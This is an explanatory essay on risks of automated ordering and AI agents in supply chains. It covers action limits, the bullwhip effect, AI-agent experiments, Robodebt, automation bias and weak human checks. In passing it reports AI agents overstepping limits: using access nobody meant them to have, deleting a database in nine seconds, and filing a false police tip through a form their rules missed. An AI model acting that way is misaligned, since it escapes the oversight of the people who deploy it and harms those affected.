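The law has required American stockbrokers to use action limits since July 2011. Before then, some brokers let customers' programs send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The market-access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011) ended this practice. Most of its requirements have a close equivalent for the distributor.

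| What a broker must do | What the distributor could do |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit | Reject purchases beyond a daily budget for each supplier and for the whole company |
| Reject orders outside set limits on price or size, singly or over a short period | Reject an order for more yoghurt than the supermarkets sell in three days |
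| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Reject a second replacement for the same truck |
| Keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits | Prevent suppliers, carriers and the engine itself from changing the limits |
| Review the controls at least once a year, with certification by the chief executive | Test the limits every year with deliberately false orders |

The SEC concluded that the financial limits had to apply automatically, before an order reaches the market, because losses can build up too fast for a later check. For the same reason, a broker must count the orders it has sent as well as the trades it has completed. The distributor should likewise count a purchase against its budget when the order goes out. If it waited for the invoice, it could send thousands of orders before the total changed.

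Brokers objected that some trading strategies send many orders and complete few of them, so counting every order in full would exaggerate the risk. The SEC allowed brokers to discount unfilled orders according to how likely those orders were to lead to trades, provided the brokers kept checking that their estimates were accurate. Brokers also warned that a filter for duplicates would reject some genuine repeat orders. The SEC kept the requirement but let each firm set its own thresholds to suit its customers.

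Knight's failure came more than a year after the rule took effect. The firm had reviewed its own controls and concluded that they complied, but the review did not cover what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings. It was the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

Compliance remains uneven. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspections by the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms that set their limits unreasonably high, exempted certain types of order, or had no procedure for returning a temporarily raised limit to its previous value. The distributor could have the last problem if an employee raised the cap on replacement orders during a snowstorm and forgot to lower it, leaving the company with little protection by spring.

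### Fewer errors and faster corrections

Automation also prevents errors, and on average it may prevent far more than it causes. Suppose employees did the distributor's 20,000 daily actions instead and got 1% of them wrong. Their mistakes would cost €80,000 a day, or about €29 million a year, compared with €2.9 million for the engine's. The product table would have to fail nearly 20 times a year, at €1.33 million each time, before the employees became cheaper.

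The conclusion depends on how much more accurate the engine is than employees. If employees got only 0.15% wrong, the engine would save about €1.5 million a year, and one table failure would cancel most of that. Employees might use the same corrupted table, but they would work more slowly, and some would notice that an order for yoghurt had turned into one for cream.

A company can also correct software everywhere at once, while retraining hundreds of clerks takes weeks. CrowdStrike withdrew its bad file after 78 minutes, and machines that connected later were safe. But some affected machines kept crashing before they could download the correction and needed a workaround, according to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of machines to be back online. A hasty correction can also spread as widely as the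 original fault, as one did at Knight.

As with the late truck, correcting the error does not undo the earlier actions. After restoring its product table, the distributor would still have about 3,300 wrong orders, bookings, notices and payments. At 15 minutes each, fixing them would take staff over 800 hours.

A comparison of averages also doesn't show whether the company can survive its worst day. Knight had serious difficulty meeting its capital requirements after the loss, and its parent company merged with GETCO the following year. A distributor with thin reserves could reasonably accept more everyday mistakes to avoid a small chance of bankruptcy.

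Action limits make that choice less stark. With an automatic stop after ten minutes, each table failure would cost the distributor about €56,000. Even compared with employees who got only 0.15% of actions wrong, the engine would remain cheaper until the table failed about 26 times a year. This estimate excludes the cost of building the stop and of any false alarms.

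## How errors grow along a supply chain

The distributor's suppliers can see its orders but not its database. If a false record makes the distributor order too much yoghurt, the dairy takes the order as a sign of what shoppers want and plans its production to match. The dairy's suppliers then plan around the dairy's orders, and the error can grow at each step. Researchers use the term "bullwhip effect" for swings in orders that get larger from the shop back to the factory.

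According to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*, executives at Procter & Gamble coined that term. Parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated even more. *Bullwhip Effect on SC* (2016) describes the same pattern at Hewlett-Packard, where a reseller's orders for one printer varied much more than its sales, and the printer division's orders for chips varied even more.

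### How a false order for 100 crates becomes 274

Each firm forecasts demand from the orders it receives. The goods it orders take time to arrive, so it needs enough stock to cover demand until the next delivery. Every change in its forecast therefore also changes how much stock it wants.

Suppose supermarkets normally order 300 crates of one yoghurt a day, and the distributor waits two days for a delivery. Its engine forecasts daily demand as the average of the last five days. It aims for two days' worth of stock, or 600 crates, including goods on their way, and orders enough each day to return to that target. One day an AI agent at a supermarket orders 100 crates that nobody asked for, which brings the day's total to 400. The distributor's engine responds as follows:

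1. It ships 400 crates and orders 400 to replace them.
2. It recalculates the average: (4 × 300 + 400) / 5 = 320.
3. It raises the target to 2 × 320 = 640 and orders another 40.

The distributor has now ordered 440 crates, 140 more than usual. Five days later the unusual day drops out of the average, the target falls back to 600, and the engine orders only 260. The same steps work for any demand:

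Order = latest demand + 2 × change in the average

Change in the average = (latest demand − demand five days earlier) / 5

Order = 1.4 × latest demand − 0.4 × demand five days earlier

If the dairy and its carton maker use the same rule, each multiplies the first surge by 1.4. The table shows how far each firm's orders rise above or fall below 300, assuming one carton per crate.

| Who orders | At first | Five days later | Ten days later | 15 days later |
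|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets | +100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributor | +140 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Dairy | +196 | −112 | +16 | 0 |
| Carton maker | +274 | −235 | +67 | −6 |

The carton maker orders cardboard for 574 cartons one day and for 65 cartons five days later. Each row adds up to 100, so no firm ends up buying more than 100 extra. The harm comes from the timing of the orders, which causes overtime one week and idle machines the next, and yoghurt may spoil in between.

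A correction can grow in the same way. If the supermarket returns the 100 crates the next day and the engine records this as a fall in demand, the distributor will cut its order by 140, the dairy by 196 and the carton maker by 274.

The multiplier is 1 plus the delivery time divided by the number of days in the average. With a 20-day average, the multiplier falls to 1.1 and the carton maker's surge shrinks from 274 to 133. With a five-day average and a ten-day delivery time, it rises to 3 and the surge reaches 2,700. A longer average is therefore an easy way to protect against a single false order, though it reacts more slowly when demand really changes. A firm that never changed its target would pass on the original 100 without enlarging it, but could run out of stock after a lasting rise in demand.

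People also put false demand into supply chains on purpose. When customers expect a shortage, they may order more than they need because they think the supplier will ration stock by order size. Chen and colleagues list this among the causes of the bullwhip effect, along with price promotions and ordering in large batches.

### How much the swings must grow

The same researchers published a general lower limit in 2000, in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. It compares the variance of a retailer's orders with the variance of its customers' demand:

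Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + (2L/p + 2L²/p²) × (1 − ρ^p)

Here *L* is the delivery time, *p* is the number of periods in the average, and ρ is the correlation between demand in one period and the next. With the distributor's numbers and unrelated daily demand (ρ = 0), the limit is:

1 + 4/5 + 8/25 = 2.12

The result assumes a constant delivery time, a moving-average forecast and a retailer that restocks to its target every period. It also assumes that demand varies around a constant mean, with each period's demand depending only on the previous period's demand and a random error. Finally, it assumes that the retailer can return surplus goods at no cost, which is unrealistic, but Chen and colleagues report simulations in which this assumption made little difference.

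The limit is exact if the retailer holds no safety stock against forecast errors. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) also derives it as an exact value by assuming the retailer knows the typical size of those errors. A real firm has to estimate that size, and updating the estimate makes its orders vary a little more.

In a chain of firms that see only one another's orders, the lower limits multiply. For three firms like those in the example, the variance of the last firm's orders is at least 2.12³ (about 9.5) times the variance of shoppers' demand. The actual ratio, calculated from the carton maker's row in the table, is about 13.5 (the sum of the row's squared changes divided by 100²).

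If all three firms could see the supermarkets' demand and forecast from it, the ratio would fall to about 6.3. A false order for 100 crates would then grow by 40 crates at each stage, to 140, 180 and 220, instead of by a factor of 1.4. Sharing data reduces the bullwhip effect but doesn't remove it. Till receipts would help more in this case, because the dairy could see from them that shoppers had bought no extra yoghurt. But if the false record were in the till data, every firm would act on it at once.

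### AI agents in the Beer Game

Business schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with the Beer Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide, without talking to one another, how much beer to order or brew, and only the retailer sees customer demand. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Deliveries take about two weeks, and players tend to overlook beer they have ordered but not received, so they order it again. The AI manager of Andon Café may have made a similar mistake with its supplies.

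In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to AI agents. They ran each model through 30 identical games of 25 weeks. Customers wanted four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on.

| Model in all four roles | Average cost | Most expensive game | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
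|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

The researchers compared the AI agents with student teams at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in all. Over 20 weeks, eleven teams spent $3,207 on average. The best AI set-up spent $652, about 80% less. It used Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap and gave all four agents that week's customer orders. The paper's appendix lists the 20-week results under another model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it is unclear which model produced them. Older models did badly without help. Costs with GPT-4o mini were more than twice those of the students, and costs with Llama 3.3 70B were nearly four times as high.

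Four weak teams raised the students' average spending, which makes the agents look better than they were. The median team spent $1,735. GPT-5 mini, without any additions, averaged $2,142, a third below the students' average, but seven of the eleven teams spent less. The best AI set-up still spent less than every team, and 62% less than the median team.

The students were unreliable too. In the 25-week games, six teams spent between $1,583 and $14,755, and the researchers left out a seventh that spent $79,879. They give the average for the six as $6,739, but the listed results average $6,239. Some variation is expected between different groups of people. But the agents in each row of the table were copies of one model with identical instructions and customers, and the worst game still cost about twice the average.

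### Separating the agents' variation from the customers'

Long and colleagues call this instability the agent bullwhip. To measure it, they repeat a game with the same customer demand and compare the orders that one firm places in the same week of each run. An agent bullwhip occurs if the variance between runs grows from one firm to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next at the same firm. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders change from week to week within one game.

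When demand also differs between games, they split the variance of an order into two parts:

Var(order) = Var(average order for each demand pattern) + average of Var(order within each demand pattern)

The variance in orders has two parts, one from customer demand and one from the agents' own inconsistency. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent plays two games with the same quiet demand and orders 90 cases in a given week of one and 110 in the same week of the other. In two games with the same busy demand, it orders 130 and 170 that week. The average orders are 100 under quiet demand and 150 under busy demand, and the variance of these averages, 625, is the part from customers. The variances within the two demand patterns are 100 and 400, and their average, 250, is the part from the agent. The total is 875, so the agent's inconsistency accounts for 29% of the variance.

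In one experiment, the researchers held customer demand at four cases every week to remove it as a source of variation. The agents' orders still differed between runs. The differences were modest at the retailer and grew larger further up the chain and in later weeks.

A simplified model shows why small inconsistencies grow. If a firm orders ten cases too many one week, its stock is ten too high the next, so it orders ten too few. Each slip therefore produces two wrong orders, and the next firm up the chain treats both as news about demand. If the random slips at each of the four firms have variance σ², the variance they cause at the factory is at least:

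2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³)

where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand a firm wants its stock to cover, and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6 and the minimum is about 56σ², compared with 2σ² at the retailer. The model assumes that slips are independent and that orders can be negative. The researchers don't claim that language models order by this formula.

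### Budget caps, repeated answers and training

A budget cap, one form of action limit, was the simplest remedy. In the 20-week games, it cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the Qwen model, which had less room to improve. In the longer games, the cap limited total spending to twice total customer demand, which cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its most expensive game by 45%.

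This cap was based on the true demand, which a real company doesn't know. If the company calculated the cap from false sales records, the cap would rise along with the orders. A high cap can also miss moderate errors. In the yoghurt example, a daily limit of twice normal demand would be 600 crates, which would not have blocked even the largest order in the chain, 574 crates.

Long and colleagues had Qwen answer 10 or 100 times before each order and used the most common answer, but orders still varied widely between runs and some were still extreme. If Qwen had a sound ordering rule and only made occasional mistakes, voting should have removed most of them. The researchers conclude that Qwen had no stable rule and often overreacted to unfilled orders or overlooked goods on their way.

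Training worked best. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a score:

1. One model plays all four roles in a batch of simulated games with varied demand.
2. For each order, software adds up that firm's costs from that week to the end of the game.
3. It compares the total with the results for the same role and week in the other games.
4. It adjusts the model so that orders with lower later costs become more likely.

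The trained model then played the standard game without a cap.

| Qwen-3 4B in 25-week games | Average cost | Most expensive game | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with a budget cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Trained | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The cap made costs about as consistent as training did, but average costs were higher. Adding a cap to the trained model brought only a small further improvement. The training required data from all four firms. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent companies rarely share their costs, so a cap may be the only one of these remedies that most of them can use.

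Costs also fell by 7% to 38% when all the agents knew the current week's customer demand. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but more advanced models did worse with the additions than with current demand alone. Rewording the goal cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised GPT-5 mini's by 22%.

### Newer models in the same kind of test

The models in these experiments were small or are now old, but two studies from November 2026 used newer ones. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small reasoning models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna) in a similar four-firm chain. At the retailer, the variance of their orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and at the supplier it was 13 to 179 times. A standard restocking formula also amplified the variance, but only 6 to 7 times at the retailer. The agents often ordered nothing for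 a few weeks and then a large batch, although there was no fixed cost per order that batching could reduce.

Amar used only three demand patterns, so he could not draw firm conclusions about individual models. Two runs of GPT-6 Luna with identical demand and settings gave ratios of 8 and 134 at the supplier. A company that tries out an ordering agent only once could see the ratio of 8 and not learn that the same agent can also produce 134.

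The test software also created false records. When a model returned no usable answer, the software entered an order of zero, which the supplier received as an ordinary drop in demand. DeepSeek returned no usable answer in 22 of its 288 decisions in the first round. Amar now counts failed answers separately.

Larger models placed steadier orders. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In normal weather, the models' orders varied less than customer demand at every firm, so the usual bullwhip effect did not appear. These models might therefore dampen a single false order that the formula in the yoghurt example would enlarge.

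The agents' supply chains still cost between 4% and 77% more than one in which each firm used a simple formula to restock to a fixed target. The researchers had tuned the formula to the demand pattern, but the agents also knew that pattern. All four models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

### Warnings that don't come true

None of these experiments gave the agents false demand data. The typhoon study comes closest, because its agents had to act on a warning about an event that often did not happen. A retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory traded for 40 simulated days, with a port between the factory and the importer. On day 11 all four received a warning of a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port. On day 15 an update raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The port then closed for three days in half of the cases. The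 odds in the warnings were accurate, so the warnings were not fabricated inputs.

A sensible response would have been small. The closure would reduce the importer's supply by about 12 units, so at a probability of 50% the expected loss was six units. Joo and colleagues compared the agents with a formula that added this amount only at the importer and adjusted it after the update.

| Model | Extra orders after the warning, if the update raised the risk (formula = 1) | Average cost added by the warnings | Share of the added cost from cases in which the port stayed open |
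|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | 17 | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | 26 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 62 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | 169 | 44% |

The warnings raised the average cost for every chain of agents. With only ten demand patterns, the increase is clearly distinguishable from chance only for Opus and Sonnet. For scale, Sonnet's chain cost 1,051 in normal weather.

Three of the four models ordered too much, and their retailers and wholesalers stocked up even though the port did not supply them directly. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler drained the importer's stock and kept ordering while the port was closed. When the typhoon came, the importer's unfilled orders were three times as large as without a warning. Sonnet also gave the least weight to goods already on their way, much like human players of the Beer Game.

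The agents were also slow to respond to good news. After an update that the storm was turning away, the formula ordered 1.9 units less than normal to use up its extra stock, while Sonnet's chain ordered 5.4 units more. If agents react to false demand in a similar way, withdrawing a false record may not stop the extra orders immediately.

An earlier simulation that Joo and colleagues cite had a similar result. Alerts sent before a shortage was confirmed led AI agents that bought medicines to more than double their stockpiling, while total supply hardly changed.

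Both supply chains were simulated, and the one in the typhoon study had a single product, a single port and a factory with unlimited capacity. Real companies can phone a supplier, cancel an order or buy elsewhere, which could reduce the losses. But they also handle thousands of products and share suppliers with competitors, which could increase the losses.

Joo and colleagues advise companies to test ordering agents on false alarms as well as on real disruptions. The distributor could enter a false order for 100 crates in a copy of its system and add up what the agent orders over the next three weeks. It would need to repeat the test many times because identical runs can differ so much.

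## What a human check is and how it gets bypassed

A human check is a point at which a person can stop or change an action before its harm is done. Companies often rely on one to catch the false records that get past their software, but putting a person in front of a screen is not enough. A real check meets five conditions:

1. Evidence: the person can consult something other than the machine's own record, such as a dock camera or the driver.
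2. Time: the person has long enough to look at that evidence and think about it.
3. Competence: the person knows the work well enough to recognise a bad decision.
4. Authority: a refusal actually stops the action.
5. No penalty: refusing doesn't cost the person pay, standing or a good performance score.

### A clerk who approves 400 orders an hour

Suppose the invented distributor requires approval for every supplier order, and one clerk handles 400 an hour:

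3,600 seconds / 400 = 9 seconds per order

One of these orders is the €6,000 replacement for the yoghurt on truck 418. The clerk's screen shows the product, the price and the reason for the order, that the truck will be six hours late, all taken from the distributor's database. If the carrier invented the delay, the reason is false, but the information on the screen is still complete and consistent.

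A phone call to the driver would provide other evidence, but it takes about three minutes, the time the clerk has for 20 orders. Ten such calls in an hour would take up half of it and leave less than five seconds for each of the other 390 orders.

The clerk may well be competent, and an experienced one might remember that this carrier often reports delays on Fridays. Whether the clerk has authority depends on what happens after a refusal. If the stock still looks short, the engine may propose the same order again a minute later, and it needs only one approval. Refusing may also hurt the clerk's standing at work. If a manager ranks clerks by orders per hour, every phone call counts against them, and if a refused order turns out to have been needed, the clerk is blamed for the empty shelf.

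False orders are also rare. At the distributor's error rate of 0.1%, the clerk sees about three in an eight-hour shift of 3,200 orders, so a clerk who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose a clerk who never refuses a genuine order catches 80% of the false ones in the morning but only 20% by late afternoon. The approval rate rises from 99.92% to 99.98%, a change managers are unlikely to notice.

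### Five ways past a check

Checks fail in different ways, and each calls for a different repair.

| How the check fails | Case |
|---|---|
| The organisation removed it to save labour | Australia's welfare department stopped having staff investigate before it raised debts |
| The action never triggered it | The false tip to the Philadelphia police went through a web form, which the agent's rules didn't cover |
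| It came after the harm | Some Australians first heard of their supposed debts from debt collectors |
| The reviewer saw only the false record | Officials gave Australia's Ombudsman a misleading account of the debt scheme |
| The reviewer approved by habit | The shopper with the 72 unwanted eggs apparently checked out the cart himself |

Approval rules can miss an action without anyone trying to evade them. If the distributor requires approval for orders above €5,000, the €6,000 yoghurt order waits for the clerk, but two orders of €3,000 go out without approval. An engine might split an order this way because the supplier has two warehouses.

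Changes to data are a larger gap in human checks, because agents often correct records without approval. If an agent replaces the bank account in a supplier's file, a person may later approve a payment to that supplier without knowing that the account has changed. AI agents have also used access that nobody meant them to have, and an approval step doesn't stop actions taken through access it doesn't cover.

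### Robodebt: removing the reviewer by design

In the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government tried to recover welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their wages. The software followed fixed rules and used no AI. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

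The Department of Human Services was already comparing welfare records with tax records before it automated the process. Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, describes the earlier checks in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, used a legal power to require wage details from the employer. The employer's payroll gave the officer evidence beyond the department's own record.

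Under Robodebt, the process became:

1. Software compared the income a person had reported with the income that employers had reported to the tax office.
2. If they differed, the department sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply or left gaps, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period, which was often the whole year.
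4. Where this average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software calculated a debt, often with a 10% penalty.
5. The department deducted the money from current benefits, took tax refunds or sent debt collectors.

An invented example shows what averaging could do. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of wages above A$100 a fortnight. She has no wages while on the benefit and reports this correctly, so she owes nothing. The software would calculate:

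A$26,000 / 26 fortnights = A$1,000 average wages per fortnight

(A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 overpaid per fortnight

A$450 × 13 fortnights = A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty

The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. The annual total in the tax records could be accurate, but the A$1,000 that the software assigned to each fortnight was a fabricated input, because nobody had observed it. Glenn notes that averaging sometimes helped people, since it could also produce a debt that was too small.

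The savings depended on removing staff from the process. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the official inquiry's overview, which describes an aim to reduce human involvement and preferably avoid it. The department stopped using its powers to ask employers for details. It deliberately left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters and told compliance officers to send people back to the website. With these changes, it planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many as before.

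In effect, the department moved the human check from its officers to the recipients, who had to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Others never saw the letter because they had moved or no longer read messages from the welfare service. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, so the department could have predicted that most cases would end in averaging. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

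Replying did not always help. Some people confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, and nobody had warned them that the software would spread it over the whole year.

By the end of 2016, when the department (DHS) was sending 20,000 letters a week, newspapers were reporting demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Ombudsman investigated, and Glenn's report of April 2017 criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help, but found the debts accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, a debt calculated correctly from a false record is accurate. The report also found that about 20% of the people who contacted the department turned out to owe nothing, a similar share to that under the manual process. This comparison left out people who never replied, who were the most likely to have their income averaged.

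The Ombudsman was also misled about whether the scheme was legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. When the Ombudsman asked for this advice, officials provided it but falsely said that the department had since changed the process. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Robodebt resumed after the Ombudsman's investigation and continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts based on averages and repaid the money.

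The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase. The lawyer Raymond Sun, in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

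That conclusion is incomplete. From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff applied the new approach by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies, and they too could raise debts from tax data when people didn't respond. A person who has to treat an average as a fact will approve the same wrong debt as the software, but more slowly. Losing the request to the employer probably mattered more, because it had given the earlier officers something to compare the record with.

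The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a clear way for people to have automated decisions reviewed, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit such systems. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed. It described a current government system in which a reviewer can only order a new assessment, and the system then decides again. If that is accurate, the reviewers lack the authority a real check requires.

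### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In an early experiment, published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false alert of an engine fire while other instruments showed nothing wrong. Every pilot who received the alert shut the engine down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce its power in response to such an alert. Asking employees how they would handle a false record is therefore a poor test of what they will do.

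A 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues found a similar problem with language models. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for the doctors with correct advice. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, so the training evidently did not remove the bias. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

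The doctors had the facts of each case and could have used them to reject the advice. The distributor's clerk has less information and far less time.

### Evidence on approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention in people who must review many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because approving 93% could be right if 93% of the requests were harmless. Detecting fatigue requires knowing how many harmful requests people approve, and companies rarely publish that figure.

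Another Anthropic analysis from 2026 found that new users let Claude Code work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"), which may reflect justified trust, boredom or both.

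Medicine has better measurements of how people respond to repeated prompts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the reminders that clinical software showed to 112 doctors and other clinicians in the United States. For each additional reminder in a patient's visit, the likelihood that the clinician accepted a given one fell by 30%. Clinicians who dismiss reminders and tired approvers who accept prompts may both be choosing the quickest way to clear the screen.

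### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time. Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They give five premises for their conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer".

1. **People have to supervise agents while they work.** Agents can take costly or irreversible steps, and testing can't cover every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent. There is plenty of evidence for such failures. It doesn't follow that a person can always stop them, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds showed.
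2. **This supervision demands more than people can give.** An agent produces plans, messages and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and the user must judge each step while also trying to get work done. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of experienced programmers who coped by taking shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent would do what its plan said. This is direct evidence about agents, though only from programming.
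3. **Constant requests for approval make people stop paying attention.** Decades of research support automation bias and the difficulty of staying alert at dull tasks. The evidence for approval fatigue among users of AI agents is thinner. It consists partly of users' own accounts, and one of the sources is a website with no named author.
4. **Long use of automation erodes the skills that supervision needs.** The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they must take over. The evidence from current AI is mixed in quality, as described below.
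5. **Careless approvals make later agents harder to supervise.** Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and they present no measurements of one.

The best evidence that using AI erodes skills comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). At four Polish centres, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the decline. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this evidence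 "initial", and writing an essay is very different from reviewing an agent's work.

Another problem is that these findings concern people who used AI to do a task, whereas the conclusion is about people who supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users of AI agents now do both at once. That fairly describes a programmer with a coding agent, but it fits less well for a dispatcher who still plans some routes by hand and reviews the engine's proposals for the rest, since that dispatcher keeps practising.

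One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but people may still manage it, and few users have worked with agents for more than a year or two.

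A company doesn't need to accept the whole argument to act on part of it. The evidence that people overlook errors in machine suggestions is strong enough to make the clerk's approvals doubtful on the first day, whatever happens to the clerk's skills over five years. If the premise about skills is right as well, a company that saves money by letting an engine do all the ordinary planning will slowly lose the people who could judge its unusual decisions. (The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as planting known errors to test reviewers, belong to the design of the review.)

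### What European law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

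The word "solely" gives companies an incentive to add a person who approves everything. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, such token approval doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to the ride-hailing company Uber on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its software linked to fraud. The company said that employees had made the final decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court concluded instead that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, so the decisions fell under Article 22. In related cases against Uber and its competitor Ola, the court also treated the automatic allocation of rides and calculation of prices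 as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers.

Under the ruling's test, any firm that assigns jobs by software and wants to rely on its reviewers should be able to show what they examined and that they could have decided differently. A log of approvals only, made nine seconds apart, would be poor evidence of this.

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates how companies design and use high-risk systems. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

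- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 covers competence and authority, but it doesn't mention time, evidence from outside the system or protection for people who refuse. A court might read some of these into the article's requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively". Awareness of automation bias is also a low standard, since the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI answers and still followed wrong advice. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that companies using high-risk systems have a separate duty to provide competent oversight.

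None of this applies yet. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for them are late. The law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

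### Which logistics systems the rules reach

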